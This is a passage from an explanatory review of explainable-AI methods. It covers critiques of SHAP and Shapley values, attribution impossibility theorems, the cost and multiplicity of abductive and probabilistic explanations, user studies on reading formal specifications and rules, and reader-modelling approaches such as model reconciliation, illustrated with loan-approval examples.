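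The most basic reply is that logical relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a disagreement between them refutes neither. Huang and Marques-Silva accept that the two differ but argue that importance should follow relevance. They point out that flipping a prediction by changing as few features as possible never requires changing an irrelevant one. This is a good argument for a reader who wants to know what would keep or flip the decision, but a weaker one for a reader who wants to know which facts counted for and against Tom.

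Marques-Silva and Huang called the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) narrowed the criticism to the choice of v, not Shapley's way of dividing it up. *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces the average output with a v modelled on measures of voting power, where v(S) is 1 if S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only in the orders where adding it completes the guarantee.

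For Amina, income completes the guarantee in four of the six orders, and the history and the guarantor in one each, so the corrected scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Tom's are 1 for income and 0 for everything else. In the alarm example, each sensor gets 1/3 and the mute switch gets 0. These scores agree with logical relevance by construction, and they seem better suited than the originals to a question like "what settled this?". But they have no sign, so they don't show that Tom's history was a point in his favour. They also give no credit to a set of features that secures the prediction in 99% of cases. Computing them exactly means deciding which sets of features guarantee the prediction, which can be hard even for one set.

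Most people who use SHAP see estimates of Shapley values rather than exact ones. Marques-Silva and Huang cite experiments in which the tool's estimates had little or no correlation with the exact values, so repairing the definition would not be enough.

### What attributions cannot tell their users

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large group of methods these predictions can be no better than random guessing.

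The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output on some baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would have on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the case.

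A complete method can give a feature the same attribution whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the score. Suppose a bank scores applicants by income alone, the baseline is an income of 0 with a score of 0, and an applicant who earns 50,000 has a score of 1. A complete method must then give income an attribution of 1. The score might rise steadily with income, so that a pay rise would help, or it might peak at 1.2 at an income of 40,000 and fall from there, so that a pay rise would hurt. The attribution is 1 in both cases. If the model has more features and adds up their effects, linearity means that the same can happen with each one.

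Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of attributions as a statistical test. The user sees only the attributions and must choose between two hypotheses about the model near a given case, for example that its output rises with a feature or that it falls. The test has two success rates, the lowest across models whose output rises and the lowest across models whose output falls. Ignoring the attributions and tossing a coin gives rates that add up to 1, and no way of reading complete and linear attributions can guarantee a higher total.

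The proof assumes that the feature can vary around the case and that the baseline includes something outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include enough functions made of straight-line pieces that one can keep a model's behaviour near the case and change it elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

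So a positive attribution does not mean that increasing the feature increases the output, and an attribution of 0 does not mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the overall survival results. The loan rule is too simple for the theorem to apply, but the same error is possible there. Amina's guarantor has a score of +1/12, yet removing him changes nothing.

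Bilodeau and colleagues found that these methods also did badly on average, both in theory for random polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem is not limited to worst-case models built to trick people. Knowing enough about a model to rule out the worst case can also make the attribution unnecessary. Someone who already knows that a bank's score always rises with income does not need the attribution to find the direction. Despite the theorem, most attribution methods work for linear models, and the gradient (the slope of the output at the case itself) is reliable for infinitesimally small changes.

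Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. If Amina wants to know whether her brother can withdraw, the bank can set the guarantor feature to 0 and look at the output. This takes one query and answers her question better than any attribution. When a feature has many values, the approach takes many queries and covers only the values tried, whereas an abductive explanation covers all of them.

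### How hard the computation is

The deletion procedure needs only one solver call per feature, but a single call may take a very long time on a large model. It returns a set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, but that isn't always the smallest possible set. If a bank approved anyone who had A, or both B and C, an applicant with all three would have the abductive explanations {A} and {B, C}. A procedure that tried to drop A first would return {B, C}.

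Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, summarise how hard it is to find the smallest reason for a model's decision. A fast method exists for linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. For decision trees the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids an explosion in running time on the worst cases. This is striking because decision trees have a reputation for being easy to read. For neural networks the problem is harder still.

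The hardest cases to compute may be rare in practice. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) studies linear models with a *reject option*, which lets a model decline to decide when its score falls between two thresholds. If the model has made a decision, the method ranks features by how much each protects the score against the worst values of the others, and adds them to the explanation in that order until the remaining features cannot change the decision. If the model has declined, the explanation must keep the score from crossing either threshold, and finding the smallest such explanation is NP-hard. Even so, this took 0.17 seconds on average for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. An earlier logic-based method took about 65 seconds and did not guarantee the smallest explanation. Anchors, a popular tool that searches for short rules by sampling, took about five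 minutes and gave no guarantees. These results are for linear models, and do not show that similar speeds are possible on large neural networks.

### Many correct answers

Which of the two explanations Amina gets depends on the order in which the deletion procedure tries the features. A bank that wanted her brother to stay on as guarantor could choose the order that produces "income and guarantor", and that explanation would still be true and come with a proof.

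A single decision can have a huge number of explanations. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features, in which the first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the total must reach 1,250. If an input has every feature, the smallest set of features that guarantees the result consists of the first feature and any 250 of the others, so there are more than 10²⁴⁰ equally small explanations.

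Explanations of the same length may also differ in strength, because the guarantee covers the predicted class and not the model's confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* gives an example from census data, where a model assigned someone to a class with 98% confidence. An abductive explanation with five features guaranteed that class, but only with a confidence of at least 51%, so it also covered people about whom the model was almost undecided. A different set of six features guaranteed at least 89%. Depending on the dataset and class, between 1% and 34% of explanations had an alternative of the same length with a stronger guarantee, but someone who receives only one explanation cannot tell whether such an alternative exists.

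Retraining adds another source of disagreement. If two features carry nearly the same information, such as annual salary and monthly salary, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stay the same from model to model, and always place one of any two features above the other. A computer has checked the four-line proof. The obvious solution is to rank the two salaries as tied, which is probably sensible.

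### How long the explanations are

Fernandes and Rocha explained decisions by logistic regression, a common linear model, and *Beyond Explaining Predictions* explained decisions by boosted trees. The table shows the average number of features in their explanations, and for boosted trees it gives an average for each of the two classes.

| Dataset | Features available | Linear model, decided | Linear model, declined | Boosted trees |
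|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 1.7 | 2.0 | – |
| Pima Indians (diabetes) | 8 | 4.2 | 8.0 | – |
| Credit Card | 29 | 15.8 | 17.3 | – |
| Adult (census) | 14 | – | – | 4.9 and 7.4 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | – | 3.2 and 3.3 |
| Spambase (e-mail) | 57 | 28.2 | 44.0 | 12.5 and 13.3 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 784 | 253 | 533 | – |

Some of these explanations are short enough for anyone to read, but others leave out few features or none. When the linear model gave no decision on a case in the diabetes data, the smallest explanation listed all eight features. The explanations in the linear columns are already the shortest that carry a full guarantee.

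Part of the reason is that the guarantee has to cover so many inputs. In the digit experiment, every pixel outside the explanation may take any value, so the explanation must be long enough to guarantee the prediction even if the rest of the image is random static, though no one will ever submit such an image. Anchors avoids this by requiring only that its rule hold in at least 95% of sampled cases, and its explanations for Spambase averaged about one feature. On the Credit Card data, it often returned a rule with no features at all. Nearly all the cases there belong to one class, so always predicting that class was accurate enough, but such a rule explains nothing about the individual case.

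Fernandes and Rocha write that shorter explanations are easier for people to inspect and act on, but they didn't test this. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller (not the Miller who surveyed everyday explanation) for the claim that more than nine features are probably too many. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite the same paper for a limit of about seven items in short-term memory, and later work for a limit of four or five interacting variables. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, repeat the limit of four or five. None of these papers tests its limit on readers of explanations. A limit on short-term memory may not apply, since someone with a written explanation doesn't have to memorise it. Several of these papers also cite experiments on the length of explanations, which are better evidence than research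 on memory.

### Giving up some certainty

If an explanation with a full guarantee is too long, a partial guarantee may allow a shorter one. A *probabilistic explanation* is a set of features that makes the prediction hold with at least a stated probability when the other features take random values. For Amina, income alone is enough for approval in three of the four combinations of history and guarantor. If the four are equally likely, {1} is an explanation with probability 3/4. It has one feature fewer than {1, 2}, which guarantees approval.

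This is a poor trade-off, but larger models can offer much better ones. In the model with 1,000 features, an explanation with 251 features can be cut to just the first, which is enough for the prediction to hold with a probability of at least 0.999999. Koriche and colleagues imagine a loan approval whose full explanation lists six conditions, including account age, citizenship and length of employment. Two of the six, income and debt-to-income ratio, might be enough with an error of 2%.

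A weaker guarantee is usually harder to compute. The deletion procedure relies on the fact that adding a feature never weakens a full guarantee, but adding a feature can lower a probability. In Tom's case, the classifier refuses five of the eight possible applicants when no features are fixed, so the probability of refusal is 5/8. Fixing his good repayment history lowers it to 1/2. A set can therefore miss the target while a smaller set inside it meets it, so dropping features one at a time may stop too early. For decision trees, a computer can find a minimal set quickly if the guarantee is full, but Subercaseaux and colleagues report that no fast method exists for a partial one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For neural networks and decision trees, even getting reasonably close to the shortest set is hard.

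Subercaseaux and colleagues found a fast method for linear models by relaxing the problem once more. It ranks the features by how strongly each supports the prediction, then adds them from the top until the probability is high enough. It estimates the probability by trying random values for the remaining features. About 26,500 tries are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many features there are. Computing the probability exactly can still be very hard, but this matters only if the target is extremely close to the true value, so the method picks its target at random from a narrow range around the one requested. An applicant is unlikely to care whether an explanation holds with probability 95% or 94.9997%, but a bank might for legal reasons, and it can request a slightly higher probability than it intends to promise. The method still has a small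 chance of failing, so the bank can only say that the explanation probably holds with a probability of at least 95%.

Koriche and colleagues keep the explanation short but give each feature in it a weight, an approach that also works for numerical predictions. In their example, a borrower is charged 8% interest. The explanation shows that a low debt ratio took 3 points off and a short credit history added 11. From a list of the two features alone, the borrower could not tell which one raised the rate.

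Koriche and Bounia look for one short list of features that explains a model's decisions in general. They pick an input at random, then a second one that matches it on the listed features, and measure how often the model gives both the same decision. For the loan rule, this probability is 13/16 if the list contains only income and 7/8 if it also contains the repayment history. Adding a feature never lowers the probability, and their method can find a nearly optimal list for any model it can query, as long as the list is short. But an average over all applicants may not describe an individual applicant well. For example, income alone determines the decision for every applicant who earns too little, but not for the others.

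These probabilities depend on what counts as a random applicant. Amina's figure of 3/4 assumes that good and poor histories are equally common, that half of all applicants have a guarantor, and that the two are unrelated. If nine in ten applicants had a good history and half had a guarantor, her income alone would secure approval with a probability of 95%. If only two in ten had a good history and one in ten a guarantor, it would be 28%. Koriche and colleagues let the user give more weight to inputs similar to the case being explained. If Amina's history and guarantor each had only a 10% chance of being different, the figure would be 99%. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a 95% explanation of a refusal as one that holds for 95% of applicants with the same profile, but their method treats all combinations of the remaining features as equally likely, which is not true of real applicants.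 A full guarantee does not depend on how common each kind of applicant is, because it holds for all of them.

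## Can people use an explanation that is formally correct?

A guarantee helps people only if they can tell what follows from it. Formal researchers have often assumed that people can, because a logical statement has an exact meaning and can always be translated into ordinary language. The few experiments on the question suggest that an exact meaning isn't enough. But the experiments behind the best-known doubts gave people a harder task than Amina would have with an abductive explanation, which limits what they show.

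### Checking a robot's instructions

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can use signal temporal logic (STL). Engineers use this language to state how a robot must behave over time, or to summarise what it has learned to do. They call a set of such requirements a *specification*. Siu and colleagues quote this one from earlier research as a simple case:

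*(A and B) or (not A and C), where*
*A = G[470, 491] (z < 1.69)*
*B = G[473, 490] (v ≥ 3.31)*
*C = F[473, 491] (y < 10.54)*

G means "always during this interval" and F means "at some point during it". A robot can satisfy the specification in two ways. In the first, z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v stays at 3.31 or more from time 473 to 490. In the second, z does not stay below 1.69 and y drops below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. Even with this exact translation, it is hard to picture what the robot will do.

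In the experiment, 62 adults looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a specification for blue's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. The specification was *valid* only if plans could meet it and all of them would win.

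In an invented example, a specification requires blue to reach the flag within 20 steps and always stay at least two squares away from red. The specification is invalid because blue could meet it without winning, by reaching the flag and then standing still. People can easily miss this because the obvious plan, fetching the flag and going home, meets the specification and wins.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas and others as text or as a tree. The text used English in place of every symbol, put each condition on its own line and indented nested conditions. The tree presented the conditions as a series of branching questions.

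On average, participants got 45% of the answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking among the three answers at random would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants leaned towards answering "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. With a real robot, this kind of mistake would be dangerous because the person would approve instructions that allow it to fail.

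The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the text. Complexity, which Siu and colleagues measured by the number of symbols (17 to 49) and the depth of nesting, made no significant difference either. But errors rose slightly with both measures, and all the specifications were short compared with those for real robots, so complexity may well matter outside this range.

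Thirteen participants were familiar with *formal methods*, the mathematical techniques that engineers use to specify and check systems. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28). The familiar participants were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Thirteen people are too few to say much about experts in general, but the result gives reason to doubt experts' own impressions of whether a specification is readable.

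Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable. Three cited social-science research to support this claim, but none built that research into its method or had anyone other than its authors interpret a specification.

### Making people show their work

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with *active learning*, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They used a simpler game, in which blue had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of red. Four of the 55 participants thought aloud and did not count towards the main results. The other 51 each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

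A control group judged directly whether a specification was valid. Two other groups first had to draw paths for the robot. They needed three winning paths that met the specification to call it valid, or one losing path that met it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, the software also checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
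|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Guessing would give 50%, so all three groups understood something. These scores are not comparable with the earlier 45%, because this test had only two possible answers. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and drawing paths did not make people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up, which left about 15 per group. An experiment that small would probably have missed an improvement of ten percentage points, so it can't show that active learning is useless. But even the best group got a third of the answers wrong, which is far too many for a safety check.

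Drawing paths may have encouraged participants to accept invalid specifications, the mistake it was meant to prevent. A specification is invalid if even one path that meets it loses, so drawing three winning paths doesn't prove that it is valid. When participants wrongly accepted a specification, the paths they had drawn usually met it. They had understood the requirements well enough to follow them but had not found a path that loses. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is close to how an automated solver searches for a counterexample. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show people such edge cases, and that researchers could test people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

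### Notation, training or task?

These results could count against formal explanations in general, or only against the symbols, the participants' lack of training, or the particular task.

Participants did no better when they read the specification in English, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. But the English version kept the logical structure, so people still had to work out what the combined conditions allowed. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example paths next to the specification, or asking people which of several specifications is valid so that they can't simply accept the only one shown.

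Training probably helps, but slowly. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study of students learning Z, another formal language. They recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. In another study, computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday habits of reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned real things. Their years of experience predicted their accuracy better than the type of training did.

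The task seems to matter most. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from a study by Greenman and others, in which students and researchers judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. These students and researchers did considerably better than the capture-the-flag participants. They also had more training and only two possible answers, so the results aren't directly comparable, but checking one sequence should be easier than considering every possible one. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses this easier task. It describes temporal logic as interpretable, but its method is for users who know what they want and can't write it as a formula. They say whether individual runs are acceptable, and the software infers the specification from their answers.

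An abductive explanation is also a claim about every possible case, but a solver has already checked it. If the bank tells Amina that her income and repayment history guarantee her approval, she doesn't have to search for an exception, so the temporal-logic experiments don't show that she would struggle. They are more relevant to a regulator who has to decide whether the bank's whole rule is acceptable. A solver can't check this unless someone first defines "acceptable" exactly. Hurley and colleagues used winning the game as a stand-in for this kind of vague human goal, such as "complete the task safely". A regulator who approved the rule after thinking of a few applicants whom it treats sensibly would be repeating the participants' mistake.

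### What makes rules slow to read

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people an easier task. Participants could see a complete set of if-then rules and applied it to one case at a time. The rules supposedly came from a machine-learning system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation (forward simulation), check one, or say whether a change to the alien's situation would make a recommendation right or wrong.

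Across six experiments, Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same conditions appeared. The table gives their estimates of the extra time people needed to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's outcome | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
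| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Defining concepts separately, not in place | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

The two effects of new concepts were clear for both meals and medicines. The effects of length were statistically significant for only one of the two, and the effect of repetition was significant for neither. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports earlier experiments of the same kind, in which extra lines and new concepts also slowed people down much more than repeated conditions did.

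Participants were faster when the rules spelled out a complicated idea each time than when the rules referred to a separate definition, even though spelling it out made the lines longer. This is surprising, because programmers and mathematicians routinely define a complicated idea once and then refer to it by name. Lage and colleagues think the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

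None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but this doesn't mean that people can follow rules of any complexity. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficult rules would mainly have slowed them down. The researchers also excluded anyone who did badly on the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people recruited. The results therefore describe only people who could already do the task fairly well.

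Still, accuracy did not noticeably fall as the rules grew from two lines to ten. This result does not support the limits of seven or nine items that several formal researchers have cited, at least when readers can keep the explanation in front of them.

The type of question mattered more than most of the changes to the rules. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a change to the situation than to make predictions, and they got more of them wrong. Amina is asking this type of question when she wants to know what would happen if her brother withdrew. Answering it directly would spare her the hardest step, whereas leaving one feature out of her explanation might save her a second or two.

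An explanation that helps people while they can see it may help less when they have to remember it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the output of a model that classified either wines or mushrooms. Some learned about the model from a decision tree and others from a list of weights. For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted 79% of the outputs correctly, compared with 66% for people who could see the weights, but accuracy with the tree fell to 64% when it was hidden. The weights were easier to remember. For wines, with the explanation hidden, people who had learned the weights predicted 72% of the outputs correctly, compared with 64% for people who had learned the tree. The weights group was also better at changing a wine's features to change its class, though it succeeded only 44% of the time, compared with 27% for the tree group.

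Neither format was better overall, even for the same kind of reader. The trees were also approximations. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had arranged for them to match the model on 90% of the cases shown. An exact rule might have done better, but people would presumably still have had trouble remembering it.

### Data scientists and their own tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists who used either SHAP or another popular tool, which displays a *generalised additive model*. Such a model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The tool's charts show the model itself, so they are faithful to it.

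Kaur and colleagues first watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The session included six common problems, one of which was that the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as analysts sometimes do when values are missing. The model therefore learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to earn a lot, and the charts showed a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One wasn't sure why 38 mattered so much but decided that it "makes sense" because the chart clearly showed it. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

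In a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, Kaur and colleagues asked what the score axis on each chart meant. For the chart that explained a single prediction, 6% described the axis accurately, another 16% were partly accurate, and more than half did not understand it at all. About half of the participants saw manipulated charts that showed the least important features as the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated it about as ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness favourably.

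Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and those with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues gave participants only a short tutorial, and people who work with a tool for months may learn to read it properly. But several of the 11 data scientists in the first study trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, rather than because they understood them.

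In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested SHAP and LIME on 46 people with technical backgrounds. Participants found SHAP's explanations harder to understand when the model had only narrowly chosen one class over another. People often most need an explanation in these cases. Participants predicted the model's output better when they also saw counterfactual explanations and examples that the model had misclassified.

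An abductive explanation would avoid some of these difficulties, because it is a list of facts and has no scores or axes to misread. Readers could still mistake it for the whole rule. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with peaks and valleys, described earlier, some participants predicted the classifier's output accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Participants' own ratings matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. If this holds more widely, it is an argument for formal correctness, because people given a flawed explanation may be unable to tell that it isn't helping them.

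### Tests that come close to abductive explanations

No published experiment seems to involve people using abductive explanations in the strict sense. The closest is probably *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026). Its explanations came from a logic program, a set of explicit rules from which a solver derives conclusions. For example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or mud.

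Saribatur and colleagues simplified the explanations by *removal*, which drops a detail that makes no difference, and *clustering*, which merges details that have the same effect, such as "water" and "mud". The program must give matching results before and after the change for every case in a chosen set. If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, the explanation can omit them. An abductive explanation can't do this, because it must also hold for flowers outside the set. If everyone who applied to Amina's bank had a sufficient income, removal could drop income from her explanation. That would be closer to how people explain things, but the explanation would no longer hold for an applicant with a low income.

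The experiment's 99 participants saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new ones without explanations. They did this for flowers, mushrooms and cacti in turn. People who saw clustered explanations made fewer errors than people who saw full ones. Those whose explanations combined clustering and removal were also faster. Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy, but only 15 people were in that group. The overall effect on accuracy was only just statistically significant, so the experiment needs repeating.

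Clustering may have helped by giving people more information rather than by making the explanation simpler. Someone who reads that a flower needs water because it grows in water doesn't learn that mud would also count. Similarly, a reader given "income and repayment history" doesn't learn that a guarantor could replace the history, whereas a reader given "income, and either a good history or a guarantor" does. The second explanation is longer and not minimal, but its reader would be unlikely to predict wrongly that the bank will refuse an applicant with a guarantor and a poor history. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) also found an advantage for rules that group alternatives. Students needed less than half as much time to use them as some older kinds of rule, although the grouped rules were also more compact.

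*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that give a single changed value with ones that give a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding compared with no explanation. This fits the idea that people benefit from learning how far an explanation extends, which formal methods are well suited to work out.

Other recent work relies on people's opinions of explanations. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) asked 12 people whether its explanations made sense, and three-quarters said yes without having to reread them. The data scientists who accepted the spike at age 38 would probably have said yes too. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people ranked explanations of a smart home's behaviour, which measures what they liked and not what they understood. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual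 Explanations* (2026) decides which of several formal definitions suits people best by using published research showing that they prefer short explanations. That is better than relying on intuition, but the explanations people prefer may not be the ones that help them.

People can also trust rules too much. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which rule-based explanations often made people rely more on an AI system's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. A proof could make this worse, because it guarantees only what the model will predict, not that the prediction is right.

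*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on people making loan decisions. Twelve participants found the rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, but twelve said that they were hard to understand and that the rules came with no reasoning. An abductive explanation would also leave Amina without that reasoning, because it would prove that her income and repayment history were enough for the bank's classifier but not tell her why they should be.

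## Can a model of the reader be built into the mathematics?

The usual formal definitions of an explanation don't mention the reader, so some researchers have added a model of the reader to the formulas. They describe what readers expect, what they wrongly believe or how long they need, and then calculate which explanation suits them. If the description is right, researchers can use it to predict how people will react before running a study.

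### Readers expect the AI to judge as they do

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, tried to predict what people conclude from a saliency map. Their theory assumes that people who know nothing about an AI system expect it to classify images as they would. According to the theory, they then compare the saliency map with the regions they would have highlighted to justify each possible label, and shift their expectation towards the label whose regions match the map better.

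In an invented example, readers see a photograph of a dog on a sofa and guess whether the classifier labelled it "dog" or "sofa". Without a map, 70% of them expect "dog". They then see a map that mostly highlights the cushions.

The theory combines the expectation and the comparison with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

*belief in a label after seeing the map = prior × likelihood for that label, divided by the sum of prior × likelihood over all the labels*

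The prior is the share of people who expect the label without a map. The likelihood represents how readily readers would have given this map as their own explanation for the label:

*likelihood = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))*

The similarity compares the actual map pixel by pixel with the one people would draw, and runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern). The number λ sets how fast the likelihood falls as the maps diverge. The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people generalise less between things that seem less alike.

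Suppose that the map has a similarity of 0.2 to what people would draw for "dog" and 0.8 to what they would draw for "sofa", and that λ is 2:

- For "dog", the likelihood is 2 × exp(−1.6) = 0.404. Multiplied by the prior of 0.7, this gives 0.283.
- For "sofa", the likelihood is 2 × exp(−0.4) = 1.341. Multiplied by the prior of 0.3, this gives 0.402.
- The belief in "sofa" is therefore 0.402 / (0.283 + 0.402), or about 0.59.

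The map raises the belief in "sofa" from 0.3 to 0.59. Only the difference between the two similarities matters, so a map that resembled both drawings equally would leave the belief at 0.3, however faithful it was. With these numbers, most readers change their minds only if the similarity to "sofa" is at least 0.42 higher than the similarity to "dog".

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 images, 59 of which an image classifier had labelled wrongly. Participants saw each image with its true label and one alternative, and guessed which of the two the classifier had chosen. When the classifier was wrong, the alternative was its actual answer. Forty-one people saw only the images, and the researchers used their answers as the prior. Another 46 also saw saliency maps. In a separate experiment, 65 people outlined the important regions for the true label and 72 did so for the alternative,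 and the researchers averaged the outlines.

Without a map, people chose the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier had chosen it for only 30 of the 89 images. This fits the assumption that people expect the AI to judge as they do. The maps made people about 14 percentage points better at predicting the classifier's answer when it was wrong, but about 3 points worse when it was right. On 33 of the 89 images, people's predictions were less accurate with the map than without it.

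The theory reproduced this pattern, including the harmful maps. It also suggests how a faithful map can do harm. If a classifier recognises dogs by their leads, a faithful map will highlight the lead, and readers who would have outlined the dog may conclude that the classifier was wrong.

Across the images, the correlation between the theory's predictions and people's answers was 0.86. This probably overstates how well the theory works, because the prior comes from people looking at the same images and would predict many of the answers by itself. Yang and colleagues also had not planned this analysis. They had planned a better test, which compared the theory with simpler versions of itself. They fitted λ to 88 images, predicted the answers for the remaining one, and repeated this for every image.

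The full theory had significantly smaller errors than the prior alone. Replacing the similarity measure with a simple sum of pixel differences removed about a third of this improvement, so most of the benefit came from comparing the maps rather than from the specific measure used. Replacing the exponential with a curve that does not fall steadily removed the entire improvement.

The drawing experiment is the weakest part of the design. People given the true label had to outline the object, while the others had to outline the regions they believed "the robot" had attended to, so the two groups' outlines may differ for reasons unrelated to the labels. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people in the true-label group because their outlines were too far from the average, so real readers may agree with each other less than the theory's average reader implies.

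The method also takes a lot of work. The researchers needed data from 178 people to predict the answers of 46 others. It could still save effort for someone comparing ten ways of making saliency maps, because the same prior and drawings can be used for all ten. But each new set of images needs new drawings, and the theory has not yet been extended from images to tables or text.

### Correcting what the listener believes

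Automated planning is the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, for example for a robot. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes an approach from this field called *model reconciliation*. The robot has a description of its task, which covers the actions it can take and what each one requires, changes and uses up. The person watching has a mental model of the same task. A plan can be the most efficient one possible by the robot's description and still look wasteful to the person, because their mental model is wrong or incomplete.

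An explanation is then a set of corrections to the mental model after which the following holds in the corrected version:

*cost of the robot's plan = lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal*

Each correction has to agree with the robot's own description, so the robot's explanation cannot rely on an invented fact. The smallest set of corrections that works is called a *minimally complete explanation*.

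The book's example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm before it moves or it may topple over. To carry a block, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the arm would expect it to pick up the block, move, and put it down, so the robot's plan takes four actions where three seem enough. Learning one fact, that the robot can only move with its arm tucked in, resolves this. The three-action plan no longer works, and no other plan takes fewer than four actions.

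The person still doesn't know that the robot must lower its torso before moving, or that tucking in the arm lowers the torso automatically. If they later learn only the first fact, the plan will look wrong again, because they will expect a separate action for lowering the torso. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest one that no later correction can undermine. Here it consists of the two facts about the torso, which let the person see that the robot has to lower its torso somehow and that tucking in the arm is as efficient a way as any. This explanation is longer than the minimally complete one but does not contain it.

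To find a minimally complete explanation, software tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, checking each time whether a better plan remains. This can take a long time, because ten differences between the two descriptions allow 1,024 combinations and each check requires solving a planning problem. Sreedharan and colleagues also give a faster method that replaces the check with simpler conditions, but it does not guarantee that the plan is optimal in the corrected mental model.

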